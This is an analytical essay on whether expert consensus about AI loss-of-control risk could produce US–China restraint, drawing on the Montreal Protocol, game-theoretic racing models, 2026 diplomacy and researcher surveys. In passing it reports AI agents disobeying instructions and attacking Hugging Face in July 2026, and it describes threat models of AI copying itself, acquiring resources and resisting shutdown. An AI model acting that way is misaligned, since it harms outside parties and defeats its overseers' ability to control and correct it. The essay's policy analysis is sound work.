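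Forecasts of that damage then fell. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone, but by 1984 its estimate was only 2 to 4%. Governments meeting in Vienna in March 1985 agreed that human activity might harm the ozone layer and that they should cooperate on research and monitoring, but they did not agree to any cuts. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted others to restrict CFC sprays as they had done, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. The Vienna Convention listed CFCs only among substances "thought to have the potential" to modify the ozone layer.

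Two months later, three British scientists reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Researchers proposed solar activity, changes in air movement, or chlorine from CFCs as the cause. Oppenheimer and colleagues explain, in passages reprinted by Grist, that most researchers had discounted the chemical reactions responsible and nearly all models had left them out. Some scientists had worried about these reactions, but official assessments had generally downplayed that uncertainty.

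The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, while scientists still disputed the cause of the ozone hole. Twenty-four countries and the European Community agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s, with a ten-year delay for developing countries. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately set the ozone hole aside because scientists could not yet explain it. Public alarm about the hole probably still helped them.

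While the delegates met, scientists were sending research aircraft into the ozone hole. They found that ozone was low exactly where reactive chlorine was high, and announced their first results two weeks after the Montreal Protocol was signed. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole, and that ozone was also declining over the populated northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it would stop making them.

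Governments then tightened the treaty. In London in 1990, they agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries, after which China and India joined. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the deadline forward to 1996. The protocol made this easier by requiring members to review the controls against the latest science at least every four years. It also allowed a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the members' consumption to tighten existing controls for all members.

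People who favour honest reporting can fairly claim that governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs, a valuable product, before scientists had settled the cause of the most dramatic damage to the ozone layer. But those scientists disagreed about less than AI experts do. By 1987 few of them doubted that chlorine could destroy ozone, and they were arguing mainly about how much and where. Governments also agreed to do more as the science became clearer. They agreed to do research in 1985, to halve CFC use in 1987, and to end it only after the cause was clear. The case shows that partial agreement among experts can support partial restraint. It is weaker evidence that governments would have given up CFCs altogether while the experts were still divided.

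### How far AI resembles ozone

The ozone negotiators had measurements that anyone with the right instrument could check, so a Soviet scientist and an American one would get the same number for how much ozone was missing. Researchers can count incidents in which AI agents disobey instructions, including the serious attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but no instrument measures how close people are to losing control. The ozone layer could also recover once emissions fell, so governments could still repair the damage after seeing it. If the first clear evidence of loss of control were an actual loss of control, there might be no equivalent of 1988, because it could be too late to repair the damage.

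Other chemicals could replace CFCs in refrigerators and hairspray, and companies such as DuPont expected to sell them. Similarly, people can use less autonomous AI for many purposes, and Bengio has proposed systems that predict without acting in an attempt to keep most of the benefits. But a government that wants the most capable AI in order to outdo its rival can't substitute a weaker one.

The comparison with CFCs is more encouraging on the number of producers. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a small group of chemical companies made most of the rest. A few companies, mainly American and Chinese, also build the most capable AI systems, so the first agreement would need few participants. Keeping the number small would be harder with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adversaries can match the leading AI systems within months. Inspectors could also find CFC plants, although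 illegal production and smuggling did occur, and a state could hide the purpose of a data centre more easily.

Cost may be the biggest difference between the Montreal Protocol and restraint on AI. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long term and bring benefits worth more than $3 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By the agency's figures, the United States would have come out well ahead even if it had cut CFCs alone, so it didn't need to trust other countries to do the same. Making more CFCs also gave no country a military advantage, and the protocol restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. By contrast, a state that unilaterally holds back on AI may give its rival a decisive advantage.

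The severity of the possible harm from AI could make up for some of this, since nobody expected CFCs to end human control of the world's affairs. A leader who took that possibility seriously might accept much greater sacrifices than the ozone negotiators ever faced. But the experts also dispute how severe the outcome would be, so this argument would move a leader who already leaned towards Bengio's view more than one who leaned towards LeCun's.

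The review clause is probably the part of the ozone treaties that would transfer best to AI. Two governments that disagreed about loss of control could agree now on undemanding measures, such as reporting incidents and sharing test methods, and commit to reviewing them as the evidence changed. Neither would have to claim that the science was settled. The Montreal Protocol's four-year reviews suited gases that stay in the air for decades, but AI changes faster. AI agents went from losing track of longer tasks in February 2026 to attacking an outside company that July, so an AI treaty with the same schedule could be out of date well before its first review.

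## The case that governments decide on other grounds

The United States estimated that it would gain from the Montreal Protocol whatever other countries did, so American leaders could support it without first settling which chemists were right. Someone who thinks that leaders mostly weigh power, cost and distrust of rivals would conclude that governments generally hold back only when it suits them, and that scientific opinion has little effect on their decisions.

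If governments decide on other grounds, restraint doesn't require agreement among scientists. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the country's internet regulator finished its rules. The Center for American Progress reports that in 2026 the US government used export controls to keep two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and that OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Neither government waited for researchers to agree about loss of control. But these steps were temporary, and neither country lost much advantage to its rival.

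Expert agreement might not be enough to produce restraint either. In the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, a leader who is sure of the danger still builds advanced AI if the rival seems likely to build it.

### Racing in full view of the danger

David Tan, a finance researcher, made this argument to policy readers in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. He describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. In an ordinary market, he writes, nobody would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but the calculation changes when the winner takes everything and the explosion would hurt everyone.

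The article draws on a mathematical paper. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two states that can each deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. *V* is the value of the system and *I* is the cost of building it. The system turns out to be safe with probability *π*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The state that comes second gets a share *S* of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are:

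- for the state that deploys first, (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for the state that comes second, *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares going first with coming second. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Going first is better once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however terrible the catastrophe would be. Deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the first state's payoff is above zero, meaning *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*). The suicide region is the range of *V* between these two values.

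For example, suppose the system costs 10 to build, has a 50% chance of being safe and would do 100 of damage to each state if unsafe, and that the second state gets nothing. Going first beats coming second if the system is worth more than 20, but the first state can expect to gain from deploying it only if it is worth more than 120. If it is worth 60, the first state can expect to lose 30 and the second to lose 50, so each would rather be first. Raising the damage to 1,000 leaves the lower limit at 20 but moves the upper one to 1,020, so a worse catastrophe makes the suicide region larger.

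Fear can even speed up the race if each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. In the original example, suppose a state thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe but its rival's has only 40%. By its own estimate, deploying first also lowers the chance of a catastrophe. That reduction is worth 10 to the state, enough to cover the whole cost of building the system, so it would rather go first however little the system itself was worth. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so a scientific consensus that the danger was enormous would increase it.

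The comparison leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. In the example, both would then get zero, which is better than losing 30 or 50. Tan excludes this because his model begins with the race already under way, so each state assumes the other will go ahead. He contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of states choosing before a race begins, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. The size of the danger matters again as soon as each state thinks the other might stop. Tan's result therefore shows only that fear won't restrain a state that is sure its rival will go ahead.

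Tan also claims that both governments know how dangerous the technology is, but the mathematics can't support this factual claim. He notes that the race sped up in 2024 and 2025 just as experts were raising the alarm. It would also have sped up if the leaders had not believed the experts.

Tan proposes either penalizing the state that deploys by an amount equal to the combined damage to both states, or sharing the system's value between them. In the original example, the suicide region would disappear if the second state got about 45% of that value. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) objects that no world government exists to enforce such rules, and proposes a voluntary scheme that would use part of the gains from the race to pay for safety research. But a state would join only if it believed that the winner would pay.

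### Restraint without trust

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. He also expects many of its benefits to take years to arrive, because people will still have to test discoveries and manufacture products. He therefore rejects the idea that the winner takes everything and argues that no single moment would let one state dominate the other. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese officials also expect a gradual competition, in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

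If Mazarr is right, a state could survive coming second. In Tan's example, if the second state got a third of the value, the system would have to be worth 60, rather than 20, before going first made sense. Besides the pledge not to attack Chinese AI projects, Mazarr wants the United States to avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that look like an attempt to subjugate others, and to improve its intelligence on AI programmes abroad. But he also wants it to keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, so his plan might make the race calmer without slowing it.

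The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to discuss slowing down. It argues that they can do this without trusting each other, as long as both understand how severe the risks of losing control would be. Before the September talks it proposed an emergency channel, an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat", regular meetings on testing and restrictions, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents. Tan's model directly challenges this argument, because in it two governments that fully understood the risk could still race. The best answer is that talks could change what each government expects the other to do, which his model holds fixed.

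### The reasons given in 2026

Xi Jinping gave no sign in 2026 of doubting that people could lose control of AI. In June, according to CBS News, he warned of "loss of control", and a month later he called on countries to keep AI under human control at all times. Chinese regulators had already raised the risk. A safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, said nobody could rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The May 2026 rules for AI agents listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

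Beijing still rejected calls to slow down, and distrust was the main reason it gave. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. The next day, the Communist Party newspaper Global Times called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. On 14 September, the state-run China Daily wrote that appeals by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Someone familiar with Chinese regulators' thinking gave Olcott, Leahy and colleagues at the Financial Times another reason, which was that strict controls were not in China's interest while the country was still catching up.

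President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings as a "sick conspiracy" on the same day that China Daily dismissed them. He came closer than anyone else to disputing the danger, but his argument was again about the rival. He wrote that only China was happy about the warnings, and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese state media, by contrast, said the warnings served the United States. Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already ruled out a pause because he expected China not to join it.

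The two governments nevertheless agreed at their Washington summit later that month to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Bessent said that future talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House announcement gave no date for opening the channel, and that the two sides had not settled which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

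Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought these modest results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If so, this is when both are most tempted to keep competing, because the United States could lose its lead by slowing down and China has a realistic chance of overtaking it.

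The next exchange was due by November. On 10 November Bessent set out aims for it, which included no commitment to slow AI development. Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on renting advanced chips remotely, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi repeated that AI must stay under human control. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by late November. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

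The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC the presidents' understanding about human control of military AI had "nothing to do with competition". He also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. This resembles the saviour premium in that he treats the danger of AI as a reason to stay ahead. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

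Throughout this record, leaders and state media gave distrust and rivalry as their reasons for refusing to slow down. None of them cited the division among scientists. This supports the case that governments decide on other grounds, but public reasons are imperfect evidence because blaming a rival is easier to defend at home than admitting doubt about a catastrophe. Tan's prediction that smaller disasters would not stop the race has also been correct so far. The attack on Hugging Face in July led the two governments to discuss a warning channel, but neither cited the attack as a reason to slow down.

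The cooperation so far has required little of either government. They agreed to the emergency channel and to something like the regular meetings, two of the five steps that the Center for American Progress proposed. Neither has announced an agreed definition of a security threat, a commitment to publish control research, or a joint presidential statement about losing control.

Expert assessments of AI risk seemed to converge in 2026, but this also did not bring the United States and China into the same international organisation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a July meeting at which participants thought the main expert reports on AI risk were converging. That summer, 29 countries signed the agreement to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization, while an American-led group for securing AI supply chains grew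 to 24 members.

### A warning from a rival's companies

A warning is informative only if the speaker would have been less likely to give it if it were false. Suppose an official in Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that the next generation of AI is uncontrollable. An American company calls for everyone to slow down. The official thinks the company would call for this 90% of the time if the danger were real, and 80% of the time if it weren't, because a slowdown would protect its lead. The official should then raise the estimate only to about 33%.

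Now suppose that a Chinese laboratory gives the same warning against its own commercial interest. The official thinks the laboratory would do this 60% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it were not. The official's estimate of the chance that the danger is real should then rise to about 84%. It can therefore be reasonable to distrust the messenger even when the warning is true.

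Amodei's essay was easy to discount in this way, because a company that cared only about staying ahead would have asked for the same restrictions on China. He asked American laboratories to slow down, but he also wanted to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". To do that, he proposed restricting China's access to advanced chips and stopping Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation.

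Chinese experts who wanted to cooperate said this made their work harder. Xiao Qian helps lead an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing that took part in unofficial talks with Americans before the September summit. She told Olcott and colleagues that Chinese safety experts wanted to manage the risks with the United States, but that Amodei's essay had worried and disappointed them because it suggested less room for cooperation than they had expected. Tying the subject to national security made cooperation harder still. Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao said the American accusations about distillation create political pressure against working together.

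In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao calls a lack of trust the main obstacle. She argues that officials who see AI as a race can mistake a rival's precautions for strategic moves. They may also mistake an accident for an attack, because a malfunctioning AI system can look as though someone ordered it to do harm. Washington and Beijing would both want to avoid that mistake whatever they thought about losing control of AI, which may be why an incident channel was one of the few things they could agree on.

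The same claim gets a different reception when it comes from inside China. Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has written that the hidden danger of human extinction from AI is "growing by the day". Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing- and Singapore-based safety consultancy, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently. The objection in Beijing was mainly about who was asking for a slowdown and on what terms.

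Before the September talks, Chinese state television said that if the United States wanted to discuss rules, it first had to show that they applied equally to American companies. The Center for American Progress replies that this is already happening to some extent, since the US government has restricted some American models, state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. A company gives stronger evidence that it is afraid when it accepts limits on itself than when it asks for limits on a competitor.

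### Agreement without restraint on the climate

Climate policy is the clearest case of scientists agreeing and governments doing much less than the science implied. In July 1997, during the Kyoto Protocol negotiations, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from new limits or would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution concerned cost and competitors, so senators who disagreed strongly about the science could vote for it.

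President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001 because it exempted China and India and would be expensive, but he also cited incomplete scientific knowledge. That knowledge improved greatly over the next twenty years, and in 2021 the UN's climate panel called human influence on warming unequivocal, in a summary that every member government approved. This removed one excuse for inaction, but the objections about cost and other countries' obligations remained. The United States has since left the Paris climate agreement twice, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990.

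Expert consensus doesn't prevent leaders from suspecting the motives behind a warning either. In 2012 Trump wrote on Twitter that the Chinese had created the concept of global warming to make American manufacturing uncompetitive, though nearly all climate experts disagreed. He later said he was joking, but the charge was much like the one he made about AI warnings in 2026.

Climate change is an imperfect comparison. Its damage builds up slowly and falls heavily on people who have no vote today, so a leader who expected to lose control of AI within a few years would have a more urgent reason to act. But restraint on AI could give a rival military superiority, a risk that closing a coal plant doesn't carry. The climate consensus has also led to some restraint. The European Union has cut its emissions by more than a third since 1990, which would be hard to explain if its leaders had ignored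 the scientists.

### How experts can change what leaders want

The argument so far treats a state's interests as given, with science weighed against them. But the political scientist Peter Haas thinks experts can shape what a state takes its interests to be. In a 1992 article he described "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share a diagnosis of a problem, agree on how to test claims about it, and want similar policies. Leaders who face an unfamiliar technical problem often don't know what their interests are, so they ask experts, some of whom take jobs in ministries and help write the policy. If members of the same network advise several governments, those governments can come to want compatible things.

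Haas's main example was pollution in the Mediterranean. In the early 1970s Algeria suspected that industrialised countries such as France were using pollution controls to hold back its development, much as Beijing now suspects American calls to slow AI. The UN Environment Programme gave laboratories around the sea equipment and training so that each country's own scientists could measure the pollution. Those scientists gained influence at home, and Algeria's government, now hearing the warning from Algerians, came to support controls it had once opposed.

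Something similar may have happened between the nuclear powers. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would make war more likely, because each side would build more missiles to overcome them. Kosygin was indignant that anyone would object to a country defending itself. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences. The political scientist Emanuel Adler gives some of the credit to American experts who developed the idea and spread it, partly through meetings with Soviet scientists. Cost probably mattered too, and the Soviet Union had reason to fear that American defences would soon be better than its own.

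If Haas is right, agreement among scientists matters more than public statements suggest, because it would already have shaped the interests that leaders later cite. Agreement among each government's advisers would matter most, and a dissenting professor elsewhere might make little difference. But climate scientists also form a large international network with access to officials, and they have not persuaded most governments to put cutting emissions ahead of economic growth. Such networks seem to have the most influence when no powerful ministry or industry has much to lose, and defence ministries and some of the world's richest companies now back AI.

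Such a network is beginning to form in AI. Participants in the unofficial talks before the September summit told Olcott and colleagues that both sides feared very powerful systems escaping control. They thought their governments might agree on shared safety evaluations, ways to disclose malicious use, and official channels for early warning. One participant sent the Trump administration a proposal, but people familiar with it saw no sign that it had gained support. Yet within about ten days the two governments had agreed to a warning channel, and by November Bessent was promising exchanges on how to test advanced models. The officials may have reached these ideas independently, since Bessent had focused on the channel in his preparatory meetings with the Chinese.

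## How wide the disagreement is and whether evidence narrows it

The advisers and scientists who met before the September summit agreed that very powerful AI might escape control, but they had all chosen to spend their time discussing that danger, so their agreement is a poor guide to what their colleagues think. Surveys of AI researchers are the best evidence of how many hold each view, because the joint reports don't include a count.

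### What researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known of these surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. In answer to one question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

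The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Someone could therefore accurately quote the median to calm a minister or the mean to alarm her.

Other participants, chosen at random, got different wordings. One asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and another limited the original question to the next 100 years.

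| Cause of extinction or severe disempowerment | Survey year | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

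These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could ruin humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of those ways combined. Yet in both years, the people asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The figure a report gives to governments could therefore double depending on which question it cites from the same survey.

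AI researchers are used to numbers, but the wording of a question still affects their forecasts. In 2023 they gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave an even chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how they were asked. The estimates were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of other rare events.

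The question on inability to control is also narrower than it looks. A researcher who expected people to permanently lose control of an AI system, but thought it would do only limited harm, should answer 0%. No large survey seems to have asked about loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, since their definition leaves open how severe the result would be.

### The people between the camps

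Many researchers fall between the two camps described in the joint reports of 2026. Grace and colleagues asked participants how good or bad the long-run result would be if machines one day did every task better than people. About 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, but only one in ten gave it 25% or more, which leaves nearly half between 5% and 25%. They resemble the middle group that the 2024 and 2025 reports included and the 2026 report dropped.

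Around 68% of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. More than half of those asked also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, a view that is compatible with giving catastrophe a 5% chance.

Koehler's findings about false balance matter for the joint reports only if experts mostly agree, and in this survey they don't. If the dividing line is 5%, the field splits about 58 to 42, much closer to the split among Koehler's economists over the minimum wage than to their near-unanimity about a carbon tax. If the line is 25%, those who see a high risk are a small minority. The size of each camp therefore depends on a threshold that the joint reports have never chosen.

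### Dates moved more than fears

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, based on answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean rose to 18.3%. Across all three wordings of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

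The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump that far when a fairly small share of participants change their answers.

Forecasts of when AI would outperform people changed far more than estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than people moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the first two surveys, yet the average estimate of catastrophe barely changed over that period. The spread of answers also stayed about the same, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean) of 22 points in 2022 and 23 in 2023. New evidence about what AI could do led researchers to expect powerful AI sooner, but it did little to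 narrow their disagreement over whether it would be dangerous.

### Who is asked, and about what

In 2023 Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 authors, offered each a $50 reward, and got a reply from 15% of those they reached. They kept the invitation vague so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to respond, and their checks found no sign of a large bias. The next survey had a response rate of 10%. Its authors thought it probably underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies, who see the newest systems first, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

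Publishing in AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, therefore also asks superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at about 0.4%. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions settled within a few years, so nobody knows how well their skill carries over to a question about 2100.

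In a May and June 2026 survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and remained a capable assistant, and at 10% if AI matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. Some of the disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Two experts could accept both figures and still give very different overall estimates because only one expects rapid progress.

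Survey results can look more alarming than this when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed. But the study counted either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as catastrophic, and a single hurricane has cost more than $100 billion. This was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and read each other's reasoning in between. That gives them a chance to converge, yet IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that their top concerns remained scattered. The most common, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in the top three of only 27% of the experts.

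Portfolio also describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still be more concerned about deepfakes.

A government can't determine from these numbers how likely a catastrophe is, but they are better evidence of what researchers believe. As a group, researchers consider the danger possible but not probable.

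### Whether knowledge explains the gap

One explanation for the disagreement is that many AI experts have never studied the arguments about safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this with a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers. Of the 111 who responded, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

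Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that anyone could switch off one that misbehaved, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. These clusters match the two camps in the joint reports quite well. But Field counted beliefs as linked when their correlation was as low as 0.25, on a scale where 1 means they always go together, so many people must have held a mixture. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

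The least concerned participants also knew the least about AI safety. Of all participants, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the central argument that AI systems might resist shutdown. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is incompatible with the paper's table.) A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

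Field concludes that better explanation of the basic concepts would help. That may be true, but the cause could also run the other way, since people who already find a danger plausible are more likely to read about it. The sample is weak support for either view because only about ten participants were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme where Field did the study. The safety researchers were also less familiar than the other participants with some standard machine learning concepts, so a sceptic could argue that they are the ones who lack relevant knowledge.

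If experts disagreed mainly because some didn't know the arguments, hearing them should narrow the disagreement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard event where Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and answered objections. The median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. The audience was self-selected and had mostly heard one side, but the pattern makes sense because experts have usually heard the arguments before.

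A much longer test had a more discouraging result. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks in 2023, the participants read background material, exchanged arguments and questioned each other. They forecast the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100.

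Over two months of argument, the concerned group's median estimate of the catastrophe's probability fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The typical concerned participant still thought the catastrophe more than 150 times as likely as the typical sceptic did.

Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other or failed to engage. They also asked both sides for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might shift their estimates. The best of these was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants estimated how much each possible answer would change their minds, and by those estimates, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

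The two groups disagreed mostly about the longer term and about how the world works. The sceptics thought that radical change usually takes longer than people expect, that societies adapt, and that an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence. The concerned group thought it natural to expect trouble from creating something more capable than humans. The sceptics' median forecast for a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. The sceptics therefore mainly doubted that things would go wrong this century.

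The study had only 22 participants, selected because they disagreed, so it can't show how the average researcher would respond to eight weeks of debate. People with views nearer the middle might change their minds much more. But the study suggests that a few good meetings between the leading figures on each side are unlikely to produce a consensus.

Experts' views may also differ by workplace. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading scientists in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than people at the leading laboratories that this automation would cause explosive growth in AI capabilities. Laboratory staff may know something that academics don't, or people who expect explosive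 growth may be more inclined to join a laboratory. In either case, a government that took its advice mainly from companies would hear a different range of opinion from one that relied on universities.

### Chinese and American researchers

Expert disagreement between countries would hinder restraint differently from disagreement within them. If nearly all Chinese experts were calm about loss of control and nearly all American experts were afraid of it, the two governments would hear opposite advice. If experts in both countries were divided in similar proportions, each government could at least recognise that the other's debate was like its own.

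Brian Tse thinks that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks. He is well placed to know, but his work mostly puts him in contact with people who care about AI safety, so his view may not hold for the engineers who build China's models.

Chinese researchers disagree among themselves. In 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a prominent computer scientist at Nanjing University, argued that serious researchers should not try to build AI with humanlike general intelligence, because it could threaten human survival. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have signed warnings alongside Bengio. On the other side, Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has long argued that large language models are the wrong route to general intelligence. His objection resembles LeCun's, but he still wants general AI built and has urged the Chinese government to treat it as a national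 strategic project.

The large surveys give only weak evidence of how common each view is. In 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than other participants did. But "Asia" includes India, Japan and South Korea, and many Chinese graduates work in California, so where someone studied is a poor guide to which government might ask for their advice. Expecting powerful AI sooner is also different from expecting to lose control of it.

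No published survey appears to have asked large samples of researchers in both China and the United States the same question about loss of control. Such a survey would need careful translation, because Chinese writers use the equivalent phrase in several senses. It should also include staff at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba and guarantee anonymity, because people at both Chinese and American firms may hesitate to call their employer's product a threat to humanity. Even a modest survey would give each government better evidence of what the other's experts think than signed statements and private conversations do.

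### The July attack as a test

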